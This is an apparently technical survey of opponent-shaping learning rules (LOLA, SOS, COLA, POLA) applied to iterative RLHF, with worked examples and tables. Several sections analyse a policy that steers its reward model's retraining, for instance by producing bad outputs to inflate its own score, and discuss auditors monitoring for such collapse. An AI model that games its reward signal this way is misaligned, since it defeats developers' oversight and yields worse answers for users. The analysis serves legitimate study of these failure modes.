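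The theorem also assumes that every player uses SOS. In the game with losses xy and −xy, two LookAhead players spiral inwards. If only one looks ahead, and both move simultaneously with a learning rate equal to the look-ahead rate, they circle the origin without getting closer. If the naive player instead moves second and responds to the other's new position, they spiral inwards again. Iterative RLHF follows this order, which is reassuring, but the published theorem does not cover it.

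### A policy that shapes and a reward model that does not

Iterative RLHF with a LOLA policy resembles the tandem game with one LOLA player. The reward model's gradient steps on its fitting loss don't account for how the policy will react to new scores. Only the policy's updates are meant to shape the other learner, so they can't conflict with similar updates from the reward model.

The policy still leaves fixed points. At a fixed point of the loop, the reward model's predicted step Δφ is zero and so is the naive policy gradient. The only part of the LOLA reward that can still move the policy is the shaping reward,

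−η e(y)⟨∇r(y), ḡ⟩.

It has no effect on the policy if it is equal for all the outputs whose probabilities the policy can change. This happens if the reward model fits every label exactly, since e(y) is then zero throughout, or if the errors and inner products balance by coincidence. Otherwise a misfit between scores and labels pushes the policy away, just as the shaping term pushes the LOLA rider.

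The consequences for the reward model vary more than in the tandem game. In the earlier example with a shared score for outputs A and B, a naive policy stays at the fixed point, an even mixture, while a LOLA policy moves to A alone. This move reduces the reward model's fitting loss from 0.125 to zero.

The example with good outputs labelled 1 and bad outputs labelled −5 is closer to exploitation. The fully foresighted policy produced some bad outputs to raise its own score, and the reward model's fitting loss rose from zero to 0.875.

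Even this case lacks the endless drift of the tandem game. A naive rider can keep giving way because its force can fall without limit, whereas the labels limit how far retraining can move a reward model. With a freely fitted intercept and full retraining, the policy's average score cannot exceed the highest label. In this example, the average score has a maximum even without an intercept.

### When staying put is the failure

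Letcher and colleagues criticize LOLA for failing to preserve fixed points, while Gauthier and colleagues criticize standard RLHF because the policy can settle at a bad fixed point. Both are right about their own examples. The fixed points of the tandem game are better than the place where LOLA stops, but the fixed point in the proof by Gauthier and colleagues lies beyond the best output.

A one-dimensional version of that proof's setting, worked out here, allows a direct comparison. The output is a single number y, and the reward model scores it wy. The policy incurs a penalty of 0.1y². The label, which equals true worth in this example, is 10·exp(−0.3(y − 3.46)²), so the best output is y = 3.46, with a worth of 10. These constants match those in the linear simulation by Gauthier and colleagues.

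A naive policy stops changing where y = 5w, and the reward model stops changing where the score equals the label. Both conditions hold at y ≈ 4.99, where the score and label are both 4.98, about half the attainable worth. The reward model scores this output correctly, but its scores for nearby outputs are wrong because the score has a slope of about 1 in y while the label has a slope of about −4.6. Its scores are therefore too low for slightly smaller outputs, and LOLA's shaping reward favours those outputs.

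| Policy's training rule | Stays at the naive resting point? | Output y where it rests | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | Yes | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| FPO, lookahead version | Yes | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| LOLA, look-ahead rate 0.01 | No | 4.27 | 8.2 |
| FPO, relaxed version, γ = 0.1 | No | 3.32 | 9.9 |
| Foresight with full retraining | No | 3.35 | 10.0 |

The look-ahead rate matches the reward model's learning rate in the same simulation, and γ also comes from that simulation. LOLA stops partway because one look-ahead step captures only part of the reward model's response. If outputs had more than one dimension, the shaping term at this stopping point would also push the policy off the line on which naive training traps it and towards the best output.

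SOS fails here because its distance criterion is designed to switch off the shaping term close to a fixed point, and that term is the only part of the gradient that points towards better outputs. In the A-and-B example, an SOS policy would stay at whatever mixture it started from once the reward model had fitted it. Letcher and colleagues knew that fixed points can be poor. They set b to only 0.1 for the prisoner's dilemma to avoid settling at a bad one, but a small b only delays the loss of shaping.

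The lookahead version of FPO has the same property for a different reason. It estimates the correction from the last change in the reward model's scores, so the estimate is zero once the reward model stops changing. The method can affect which resting point the policy reaches by altering the path of training, but it cannot move the policy away from a resting point. This is a weakness in a method meant to restore the steering term, because the steering gradient generally remains non-zero when standard RLHF has converged, as Gauthier and colleagues point out.

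They suggest that auditors could monitor that remainder to detect alignment collapse during deployment. A non-zero remainder shows that the policy could raise its future score by steering the reward model, but not that its current outputs are bad. Regularisation alone can leave a remainder, even when the labels are correct and no answer is overrated.

The resting point in the one-dimensional example does not meet the definition of a stable fixed point, because the Hessian there is not positive semi-definite. But the Hessian's eigenvalues are both positive, so a naive, LookAhead or SOS policy returns to the point after a small disturbance if the learning rates are small enough. A point can have either kind of stability whatever its true worth. The definition uses only the gradients of the policy and the reward model, so a point where raters have been fooled can satisfy it as easily as any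 other.

Moving away from the fixed point improves the outputs here only because the labels equal true worth. If the labels peaked at a different output than true worth does, a method that preserved the fixed point might do less damage.

### Reward models that anticipate the policy

Some methods reverse the roles and have the reward model anticipate how the policy will learn. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) make the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. They object that standard preference-based training fits the reward model as though its data were fixed, when the data come from a policy trained on the reward model's scores.

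In the notation used so far, the policy responds to the reward model's parameters φ with θ*(φ), the parameters that maximise its expected reward. The reward model then minimises L(θ*(φ), φ), which is its fitting loss on the outputs of the policy that its own scores will produce. The total gradient is

∇_φL + (dθ*/dφ)ᵀ∇_θL, with dθ*/dφ = −(∇²_θθJ)⁻¹∇²_θφJ.

This has the same form as the policy's total gradient, with the players swapped. The first part is ordinary reward-model fitting. The second accounts for how the scores change the policy, and therefore which comparisons will enter the loss.

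The algorithm, A-PARL, approximates the best response by running multiple policy-gradient steps between reward updates. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the reward model's objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T updates. They assume that every reward function has a unique optimal policy, the curvature at the policy level is bounded away from zero, and the algorithm has exact derivatives. The result guarantees an approximately stationary point of the reward model's objective, but the policy there may still be poor.

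They tested A-PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door and press a button. Simulated teachers compared pairs of trajectories according to a known reward, with human-like mistakes and short-sightedness added. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL reached high returns sooner than PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method, and needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples. After half a million steps in the door task, the robot trained with A-PARL could open the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE was still stuck. These tests are evidence that anticipation by the reward model helps in small control problems where the teachers' judgements come from the true reward. They cannot reveal mutual arrogance, because the policy is an ordinary learner.

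A reward model that leads also has its own incentive to steer the policy, because its loss falls if the policy produces outputs that are easy to judge. The tests were not designed to expose this incentive. Suppose a policy can write two kinds of answer, and developers compare only answers of the same kind. Raters split 90 to 10 over the first kind and 60 to 40 over the second. Even with perfect predictions, the reward model's average loss per comparison is 0.33 for the first kind and 0.67 for the second. Raising all scores of the first kind by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged but draws the policy towards that kind, which lowers the loss, as in the biased-coin example. The second kind may nevertheless be more valuable.

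*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* avoids this incentive because its leader, the reward provider, maximises the user's expected utility instead of fitting labels. If scores must lie between 0 and B, the leader's best choice is to give B to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value to the user of the resulting policy's answers.

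The paper's example is a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If these values are used as reward scores with a KL penalty weight of 1, the neutral answer's share rises to only 23 per cent and the user's average value is 1.23. Scores of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69 per cent and the average to 1.69. The leader does better by exaggerating the user's preferences because the KL penalty predictably keeps the policy close to the base model.

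The paper also explains why PARL is hard to apply to language models. PARL's gradient contains the inverse of the policy's matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical to compute for models that large. The threshold rule needs only sampled answers from the base model, but it never retrains the underlying preference model on the policy's outputs, so it doesn't address the loop studied here.

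### If both sides anticipate

A developer could combine the two approaches and train a foresighted policy against a foresighted reward model. Each one's update would then rest on the false assumption that the other simply follows its own gradient. The same is true of two LOLA learners in the tandem game, where the results suggest that both losses could end up higher than if neither learner had anticipated the other's update. Better prediction might not fix this, since Willi and colleagues found that arrogance can persist even when each learner predicts the other's update correctly.

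The analogy fails if the reward model fits every label exactly. The reward model's shaping term is proportional to ∇_θL, the effect of the policy's mix of outputs on the fitting loss. With an exact fit, the loss is zero for every output, so this effect disappears, along with the policy's own shaping term. Two anticipating learners then have no incentive to influence each other at a fixed point. In the tandem game the conflict remains, because at every fixed point each rider would still gain if the other eased off.

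If the reward model cannot fit all the labels, the result depends on whether each side's attempt to influence the other makes the other worse off. Suppose the reward model has no intercept, r = φx, and two outputs, x = 1 and x = 2, are labelled 1 and 4. When a tenth of the outputs are x = 2, the best fit is φ = 1.31, which gives x = 2 a score of 2.6, well below its label. A foresighted policy produces x = 2 more often to raise φ, which increases the fitting loss from 0.14 at a tenth to 0.20 at a fifth. A foresighted reward model lowers φ to weaken the policy's incentive to produce x = 2, the output that is hard to fit, and this reduces the policy's score. Each side makes the other worse off, as in the tandem game, and the reward model also discourages the output with the higher label.

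With the good and bad outputs labelled 1 and −5, the pushes are not mutually harmful. The bad output is hard to fit, so a foresighted reward model raises φ to make that output less attractive to the policy. This also raises the score of the good outputs, which make up most of what the policy produces. These calculations give only the direction of each push from a given starting point, not where two anticipating learners would settle.

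No one appears to have published a test with a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues' survey of related work covers methods in which either the policy or the reward model leads, but none in which each anticipates the other.

The closest evidence comes from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Like a reward model, the discriminator scores another model's outputs and keeps learning from them, but its objective is directly opposed to the generator's. Letcher and colleagues trained a generator and discriminator with the same learning rule to reproduce a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. Two naive learners failed, jumping between parts of the mixture or collapsing onto a few of them. Two LOLA learners covered the whole mixture within 8,000 iterations, as did two SOS learners, while LookAhead took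 much longer.

After 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, however, the LOLA pair often moved away from the correct distribution again, while the SOS pair stayed there. Letcher and colleagues suggest that LOLA may drift because it keeps optimizing to exploit the other network's learning. They report the drift as an observation and give no figures for it.

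## Does LOLA's inconsistency carry over?

A LOLA learner predicts that the other learner will take one naive gradient step. When two LOLA learners train together, both predictions are wrong, a fault that Willi and colleagues call inconsistency. This fault does not carry over to a reward model that takes one naive gradient step, because the policy's prediction is then correct. But developers usually retrain reward models in other ways, and a policy that predicts the wrong kind of retraining can choose a poor mix of outputs.

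### Predicting the predictor

One possible fix is for each learner to assume that the other uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tried this in the original LOLA paper and called it second-order LOLA. If both learners adopt it, however, each is wrong again, because it expects a first-order learner but faces a second-order one.

Higher-order LOLA (HOLA) continues the sequence. Let h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ be the two learners' steps at order n. The next order is

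h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ¹, θ² + h₂ⁿ)] and h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L²(θ¹ + h₁ⁿ, θ²)],

starting from steps of zero at order −1. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. The gradient includes the effect of θ¹ on the predicted step h₂ⁿ, so every order needs one more derivative of the losses than the order before it.

If the steps and their derivatives converge as n grows, the limiting rule predicts itself correctly. They do not always converge. In the tandem game, where two riders facing opposite ways apply forces x and y, Willi and colleagues prove that at α = 1 each rider's step is

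hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

At a stable fixed point, where x + y = 1, a naive rider adds no force, a first-order rider adds 4 units, a second-order rider 12 and a third-order rider 28. With each higher order, a rider expects the other to push harder. It also expects each unit of its own force to reduce that push by two units, so it pushes harder still. Repeating the recursion with other values of α shows that the orders converge only when α is below about 3/8.

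### Learning consistent rules

Willi and colleagues define consistency without any recursion. Two update rules f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for all parameters,

f₁ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂)] and f₂ = −α∇₂[L²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)].

COLA looks directly for a pair of update rules in which each is the LOLA response to the other player's actual rule. It uses two neural networks, which both take the two players' parameters as input and each return an update for one player. Training samples parameters at random from a chosen region and reduces the difference between each network's update and the LOLA response to the other network's update. The trained networks then supply the updates when the players learn the game. COLA needs no derivatives of the losses beyond the second, however many levels of prediction a consistent pair would correspond to.

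The gap between the two sides also measures how inconsistent any other rule is. The figures below are for the tandem game, averaged over 1,000 sampled pairs of forces.

| Rule | Consistency loss at α = 1 | Consistency loss at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 128 | 0.08 |
| Sixth-order LOLA | 131,072 | 0.000002 |
| COLA | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

These figures are squared gaps, although the published caption calls them logarithms. At α = 1, the first-order and second-order steps differ by 8 for each rider, which gives 2 × 8² = 128. Extra orders therefore shrink the gap at the low rate and greatly widen it at the high one, while COLA finds a consistent pair at both.

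COLA does less well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in the tandem game, which has simple quadratic losses. At α = 0.03, its consistency loss in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, so the learned rules are less consistent than the LOLA rule they were meant to improve on. At α = 1, COLA's loss is 1.06, still far below fourth-order LOLA's 381.

Outcomes also depend on the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.03, every method that Willi and colleagues tested ended in mutual defection. At 1.0, LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy that resembles tit-for-tat, and higher-order LOLA diverged. Greater consistency thus did not produce better cooperation than LOLA's.

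COLA's clearest success was in a two-choice version of the Ultimatum game from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020). A proposer splits $10 either fairly, $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8. The responder always accepts a fair split but can reject an unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder learns to accept unfair offers because $2 is better than nothing. The proposer does better with fair offers only if the responder accepts unfair ones less than five eighths of the time, so a responder that shapes the proposer has a reason to reject them.

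Of the methods compared, including LOLA and SOS, only COLA consistently found the fair split at a high look-ahead rate. At low rates, every method ended with the unfair split. This is evidence that consistency can help when each player strongly influences the other, but the players in this game have only one parameter each, and even in the prisoner's dilemma they have only five.

### Correct predictions and arrogance

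Willi and colleagues disproved researchers' suspicion that inconsistency caused LOLA's arrogance. The idea was that if each rider in the tandem game wrongly expects the other to give way, correcting the expectation might stop them both from pushing. The disproof uses two pairs of consistent rules for the game at α = 1. Both riders use the step −2(x + y + 1) in the first pair and −½(x + y − 2) in the second.

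Neither pair preserves the stable fixed points at x + y = 1, where the first rule changes each rider's force by −4 and the second by +½. The second rule takes the riders to x + y = 2 in a single step and keeps them there, with a combined loss of 4 instead of the 0 that naive riders reach. The first rule is worse because the forces grow without limit, even though each rider predicts the other perfectly. It has a fixed point at x + y = −1, but the distance from that point triples at every step.

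The two pairs also show that the consistency equations can have more than one solution, so correct prediction does not by itself determine what a learner should do. In practice, COLA found similar solutions in repeated training runs. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that, at any look-ahead rate, no consistent pair of linear rules preserves more than one of the tandem game's infinitely many fixed points.

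Wrong predictions account for about half of the damage from LOLA's arrogance at α = 0.1, where higher-order LOLA converges. Two exact LOLA riders come to rest at x + y ≈ 1.31, with a combined loss of 0.82. Two riders using the consistent limit come to rest at 1.17, with a combined loss of 0.40. The remaining loss occurs because each rider is right to expect some concession. For every extra unit of force one rider applies, the other's next step falls by about 0.15, and both riders exploit this at once.

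Consistency has a firmer advantage in the game with losses xy and −xy. Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS diverge for every α above 1, while the linear consistent rule converges to the origin for any α, and faster when α is higher. At α = 1, each step reduces the squared distance from the origin to two ninths of its previous value. The benefit is stability when the learners strongly influence each other, not a cure for arrogance.

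### Competitive gradient descent

A formula for the infinite-order limit would have made both the recursion and COLA's networks unnecessary, and one seemed to exist. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed a rule in which the players approximate the game locally, add a penalty for large steps, and move to the Nash equilibrium of the approximation. The approximation keeps the product terms that link the players' moves. The resulting update is

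−α(I + αH₀)⁻¹ξ,

where I is the identity matrix, ξ stacks the players' ordinary gradients, and H₀ is the part of the game's Hessian that links one player to another. Expanding the inverse as a series gives one correction after another. The first term is naive learning, and adding the second gives the best reply to a naive opponent. Adding the third gives the best reply to an opponent who makes that reply, and so on. Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that the series would recover higher-order LOLA.

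Willi and colleagues prove that competitive gradient descent recovers higher-order LookAhead rather than higher-order LOLA. Each added term corrects the prediction of the other player's move but treats that move as fixed, so the update has no term for shaping it. This also follows from the formula, in which the update is a matrix times ξ, the vector of each player's gradient of its own loss, and is therefore zero wherever all of those gradients are zero. As a result, competitive gradient descent preserves the fixed points that LOLA leaves in the tandem game, and it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Later work has adopted the correction. For example, *ApproxED* (2023) cites it when describing competitive gradient descent for more than two players.

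A policy trained with competitive gradient descent would therefore share LookAhead's limitation. It would get no credit for changing the reward model's scores, however accurately it predicted them.

### A reward model that takes the predicted step

An ordinary reward model does not anticipate the policy's updates, so it is an order-0 learner whatever the policy does. The right order for the policy is therefore 1, and the recursion stops there. First-order LOLA predicts that the reward model will take the step −η∇_φL, and this prediction is correct if developers take exactly that step.

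Letcher and colleagues object that an opponent does not yet have access to the learner's new parameters. This objection does not apply here either, because developers refit the reward model to the updated policy's outputs.

Adding orders would therefore make the policy's prediction worse. The original LOLA experiments give a rough idea of how much this could lower its return. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a first-order agent earned −1.28 per round against a naive learner, while a second-order agent earned only −1.46 because it wrongly assumed that its opponent was also a LOLA learner. COLA would introduce the same error, because its equations assume that each learner is trying to shape the other's learning.

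### Expecting the wrong retraining

Even a policy of the right order can rest on wrong assumptions about how the reward model is trained. In Gauthier and colleagues' paper, for example, the theory assumes full retraining and the relaxed correction assumes one plain gradient step. The reward model in their neural-network simulation instead learns with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, along with weight decay and a buffer of stored outputs.

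The earlier two-answer example gives a sense of the harm. In that example, the good answer correctly scores 1, while the bad answer scores 1.5 but has the label 0. A LOLA policy that assumes one step at η = 0.5 gives the bad answer a third of the time (q = 1/3). The table shows the results of that choice under different kinds of retraining.

| Actual retraining | Best share of bad answers | Best average score | Average score at q = 1/3 | Average label at the best share |
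|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, η = 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0 |
| One step, η = 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Twenty steps, η = 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Full retraining | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 |

When the reward model learns faster than the policy predicts, the policy gives too many bad answers. With full retraining, it scores 0.67 out of a possible 1. A naive policy would give only bad answers and score 0. When the reward model learns more slowly than predicted, the policy is too cautious. At η = 0.1, it scores 1.15 out of a possible 1.35.

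That second mistake benefits the user. At q = 1/3 the average label is 0.67, whereas a policy that knew the true rate would give only bad answers, with an average label of 0. The policy's loss from a wrong prediction is therefore a poor guide to the user's loss. In this example, a developer who wants good answers should have the policy overestimate how quickly the reward model learns. This helps only if raters prefer good answers, because a policy that expects faster learning moves further towards whatever they prefer.

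Hutter notes that using a look-ahead rate much larger than the other learner's real rate amounts to looking several steps ahead. Instead of modeling twenty steps at η = 0.1, a policy could assume one step at η = 2. It would then choose q = 1/12, close to the best share of 0.10, and lose almost nothing. This works here because the bad answer's score has moved only a modest part of the way to its label. It would fail if a single large step overshot the best fit.

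Other details change the form of the reward model's response as well as its speed, so adjusting the rate would not correct for them.

- **Adam.** On its first step after a reset, Adam moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. The bad answer's score then falls by η whether the policy gives that answer often or rarely. The shaping term is zero, although the LookAhead term is not. On later steps Adam divides by a running average of past gradients, so the policy's mix of answers matters again.
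- **Stored outputs.** If only a tenth of the training data is new and all the rest are good answers, one step at η = 0.5 has the effect of a step at η = 0.05. The policy's best share of bad answers is then 1.
- **New raters or guidelines.** The shaping term depends on the labels that the next batch will get. If new guidelines raised the bad answer's label from 0 to 2, the reward model would be underrating it, and a correction based on the old labels would have the wrong sign.
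- **Restarts.** Developers may discard the old reward model and train a new one. If every score starts at 0, the bad answer begins with its correct score and the old error disappears, even if the policy never gives that answer. A one-step prediction from the old parameters says nothing useful about the new ones.

No published experiment appears to test what happens when a policy is trained to anticipate one kind of reward model retraining and the reward model is then retrained differently. Developers could reduce the mismatch by running their actual retraining code on outputs from a trial policy and measuring how the scores change. This would not show how future raters will judge, and a neural reward model trained from a new random start can end up with different parameters even on the same data.

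Another option is to learn the opponent's response from experience. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the shaping agent changes its parameters only at the end of a trial, after its opponent has updated several times. Its results therefore reflect how the opponent actually learns, without needing a formula for that learning. For a reward model, each trial would include several rounds of retraining, with fresh labels each time.

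*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses an optimiser that knows only that its opponent follows one of N candidate learning rules, each with a memory of m rounds. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithm secures at least half of the best possible payoff, less a shortfall that grows in proportion to √(NmT) + m. The guarantee is useful when T is large. With N = 3, m = 5 and T = 15, the shortfall is 20 before any constant factor, which is more than the whole payoff if each round is worth at most 1. A developer who retrains the reward model only 15 times therefore could not rely on this guarantee.

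### When the regress returns

The regress can start again with the developers who run the training. Suppose they correct the reward model harder when bad answers become common, setting η = 1.5q in the two-answer example. A policy that treats the current η as fixed settles at q = 1/3, where η is 0.5. A policy that accounts for the developers' rule, under which more bad answers also bring faster correction, settles at q ≈ 0.27.

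This is still an ordinary prediction problem, because the rule is fixed. The regress begins when the developers choose the rule by predicting the policy's response. If they foresee a share of 0.27 and double the factor to 3, a policy trained to expect 1.5 again expects the wrong factor. A policy that foresees the doubling would choose q ≈ 0.19, and the developers could then take that into account. A reward model that anticipates the policy by design, as in PARL, creates the same problem even if the developers don't change their plan.

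The regress ends if developers decide on full retraining in advance and keep to it. The best share of bad answers is then 0, and the policy has no further response to predict. This makes the developers the leader in the Stackelberg game, but it also means they can't adjust the procedure when the policy finds a weakness in it.

Commitment is harder when different parties control the two learners. Hutter treats the choice of learning rule as a game between the parties who deploy the agents. In his simulations of the tandem game, two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Each party therefore gains by choosing LOLA whatever the other does, and both do worse than if they had both chosen SOS, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that trains both its policy and its reward model can avoid this by choosing both learning rules together. A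 company that trained its policy against another company's regularly updated reward model would need an agreement with that company to do the same.

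## Does the result depend on how the reward model is parameterised?

LOLA predicts a step in the other learner's parameters, but those parameters affect returns only through the learner's behaviour. Two neural networks with different weights can behave identically, yet LOLA may update them differently. Zhao and colleagues discovered this fault and designed POLA to remove it. A version of the fault also affects reward models, because two models that give every output the same score can create different incentives for a policy that anticipates their retraining.

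### Same behaviour, different updates

In one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma with five-number policies. Normally, each number sets the log-odds of cooperating in one situation. They changed the basis so that one of the numbers also affects the other situations. Raising that number by one adds one to the log-odds of cooperating after only the partner defected, and subtracts two from each of the other four log-odds. The agents can still express all the same policies, but LOLA never found tit-for-tat in this version.

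In another demonstration, two different settings of one network's weights produced the same policy. A single LOLA update from each setting led to very different policies, while an approximate POLA update led to similar ones.

The table shows the average probability of cooperating after training, over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those in the original LOLA paper.

| Rule and policy type | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After both defected |
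|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, five numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, five numbers | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| POLA, changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In the changed basis, LOLA agents learned a policy of cooperating almost only after being exploited. Two agents with this policy defect from the start, so neither is ever exploited. The basis therefore affects which policy the agents learn as well as how fast they learn it.

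### Penalising changes in behaviour

POLA builds on the proximal operator, which minimises a function f while penalising distance from the current point v:

prox(v) = argmin over x of f(x) + ‖x − v‖²/(2λ).

An ordinary gradient step, v − λ∇f(v), minimises the linear approximation of f at v plus a penalty on the distance that the parameters move. This distance depends on the parameterisation. POLA instead penalises a divergence D between the old and new policies, such as the KL divergence.

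Write π¹ and π² for the current policies, and π̃¹ and π̃² for candidate policies with parameters θ̃¹ and θ̃². Learner 1 chooses the θ̃¹ that minimises

L¹(θ̃¹, θ²′(θ̃¹)) + β_out D(π¹ ‖ π̃¹),

where θ²′(θ̃¹), learner 2's predicted response, is the θ̃² that minimises

L²(θ̃¹, θ̃²) + β_in D(π² ‖ π̃²).

The weights β_out and β_in set how strongly to penalise each learner for changing its behaviour. Replacing both losses with linear approximations and both divergences with squared parameter distances gives LOLA.

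Zhao and colleagues prove that this ideal form of POLA is invariant to parameterisation. If two starting points have the same pair of policies, learner 1's updated policy is the same from both. This holds because every term in the two objectives depends on the parameters only through the policies.

The theorem assumes that each minimisation has a unique solution. Neural networks violate this assumption when different weights produce the same policy, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The argument still holds if the best policy is unique, even if several sets of weights produce it. It doesn't cover two architectures that can express different policies, because their best achievable updates may differ.

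Solving the nested problem exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues use two approximations. One of them, outer POLA, keeps the behavioural penalty for learner 1 but predicts an ordinary gradient step for learner 2. It repeats gradient steps on learner 1's objective until they converge, recalculating learner 2's response each time. The predicted step still depends on how learner 2 is parameterised, which matters when learner 2 is a reward model.

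POLA-DiCE works from sampled episodes and approximates both minimisations with a fixed number of gradient steps. In the main experiments, each policy update used 200 outer steps for learner 1, each with 2 inner steps for learner 2. Every step needed a new batch of 2,000 simulated episodes, so one update took 600 batches, compared with two for LOLA-DiCE. Learner 1 also differentiates through the inner steps, so adding more of them uses more memory and forces smaller batches.

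### How well POLA works

With exact returns, outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both five-number and neural-network policies, and it kept most of its success in the changed basis. But the test for tit-for-tat allowed a fair amount of cooperation after a defection, and outer POLA did less well in the changed basis when cooperation brought little benefit. At the lowest benefit that still made the game a dilemma, its agents cooperated in the first round only 60 per cent of the time on average.

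Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent networks that remember the whole history of play. Over ten runs, POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected. LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect unconditionally.

In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward of one third of a point per step, while LOLA-DiCE agents soon learned to take every coin. These LOLA results can't be compared with those from 2017, partly because Zhao and colleagues fixed a bug that had given the red agent every coin both agents reached at the same time.

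*Best Response Shaping* (2024) also says that POLA agents learn to cooperate in both games in a way that partners cannot exploit. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reproduced the outer POLA results and entered versions of LOLA and POLA with opponent models in tournaments. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA came second of nine with an average of 1.96 points per round, and POLA came fifth with 1.79. POLA ranked higher in matching pennies and Stag Hunt. Invariance thus makes POLA agents reciprocate more reliably with each other, but it does not guarantee a higher score against other kinds of learner.

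The test most relevant to reward models varied only how an agent represented its opponent, while the agents' own policies were each defined by five numbers. LOLA still learned tit-for-tat when the opponent model was a neural network, but when the model's parameters were expressed in a changed basis, LOLA cooperated only 23 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation. POLA succeeded with all three types of opponent model. LOLA can therefore fail solely because of how the other learner is parameterised.

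### Rescaling a reward model

A LOLA policy trained against a reward model follows an ordinary policy gradient on a modified reward. That reward depends on how the reward model is parameterised, because the LookAhead and shaping terms contain inner products of score gradients taken with respect to the reward model's parameters. The policy's parameterisation affects how it optimises the modified reward, as in standard RLHF.

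A linear reward model shows the effect. Write its score as r = cψx, where x is a feature of the output, ψ is the trained parameter and c is a fixed scale. The gradient of the score with respect to ψ is cx. One reward-model step therefore changes ψ by −ηc E[e(y)x], and it changes the score of an output with feature x′ by

−ηc² x′ E[e(y)x].

If c = 3 and ψ starts at a third of its original value, every score is unchanged, but one step moves the scores nine times as far, and the LookAhead and shaping terms are nine times as large.

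In the earlier two-answer example, the good answer correctly scores 1, while the bad answer scores 1.5 but has the label 0. If the table stores each score as cψ, the best share of bad answers for a LOLA policy is 1/(6ηc²), capped at 1. At η = 0.1, the policy gives bad answers all the time when c = 1 and 19 per cent of the time when c = 3.

This difference is a correct prediction if developers take one plain gradient step on ψ, because the rescaled reward model then learns nine times as fast. It is wrong if they retrain another way. After full retraining, both versions score the bad answer 0, so the policy should respond to them identically. Adam's first step after a reset ignores the gradient's size, so the rescaled model's scores move three times as far as the original's.

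A developer can offset a common scale c by dividing the look-ahead rate by c², but can't do this for scales that differ between parameters. Suppose a reward model scores detail and warmth. The policy's outputs average 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, and one overrated answer has 1 for detail and −1 for warmth. If both scales are 1, the inner product in that answer's shaping reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the warmth scale is 3, it is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. For an error of one point and η = 0.1, this changes a penalty of 0.05 into a bonus of 0.35, although the reward model's scores are the same in both cases.

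The scale of the score gradient can vary even within one network. If r = v · max(0, ux) and x is positive, the weights u = v = 1 and the weights u = 1/3, v = 3 give identical scores, but the squared length of the gradient is 2x² for the first pair and about 9.1x² for the second. LOLA can thus be sensitive to how a reward model is parameterised, as Zhao and colleagues found it was for policies.

### Which FPO corrections inherit the problem

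The relaxed FPO correction contains the squared length of the score gradient, so it grows ninefold in the c = 3 example and about 4.6-fold for the second pair of network weights. Gauthier and colleagues note that replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix corresponds to optimisers without adaptive scaling, and they leave corrections suited to Adam for future work.

Adjusting the strength parameter γ can compensate for rescaling all of the reward model's parameters by the same factor, but no single value of γ can correct for rescaling them by different factors. The value of γ was 0.005 in the neural-network simulation and 10 in the language-model test. Parameter scale may explain part of that difference, but the two tests also used different kinds of feedback and different measures of error.

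The pointwise lookahead correction, r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y), contains no gradients, so it depends on the parameterisation only if the actual change in scores does. The pairwise version divides one inner product of gradients by another, so a common scale cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator, but uneven scales do not.

The exact best-response correction does not depend on the parameterisation if the fit is unregularised and H is invertible. In the linear example, changing the scale multiplies each of the two score gradients by c and H by c², so the product containing H⁻¹ stays the same. The same cancellation holds for any smooth, invertible change of parameters, because the gradient of the fitting loss is zero at the best fit and so no extra second-derivative term appears.

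Regularisation breaks this invariance. Suppose every output has x = 1 and the label 1, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.25ψ². Full retraining gives a score of 0.67 when c = 1 and 0.95 when c = 3, because the model with c = 3 needs a smaller ψ to produce the same score. The exact correction then differs between the two models, as it should, because retraining gives them different scores.

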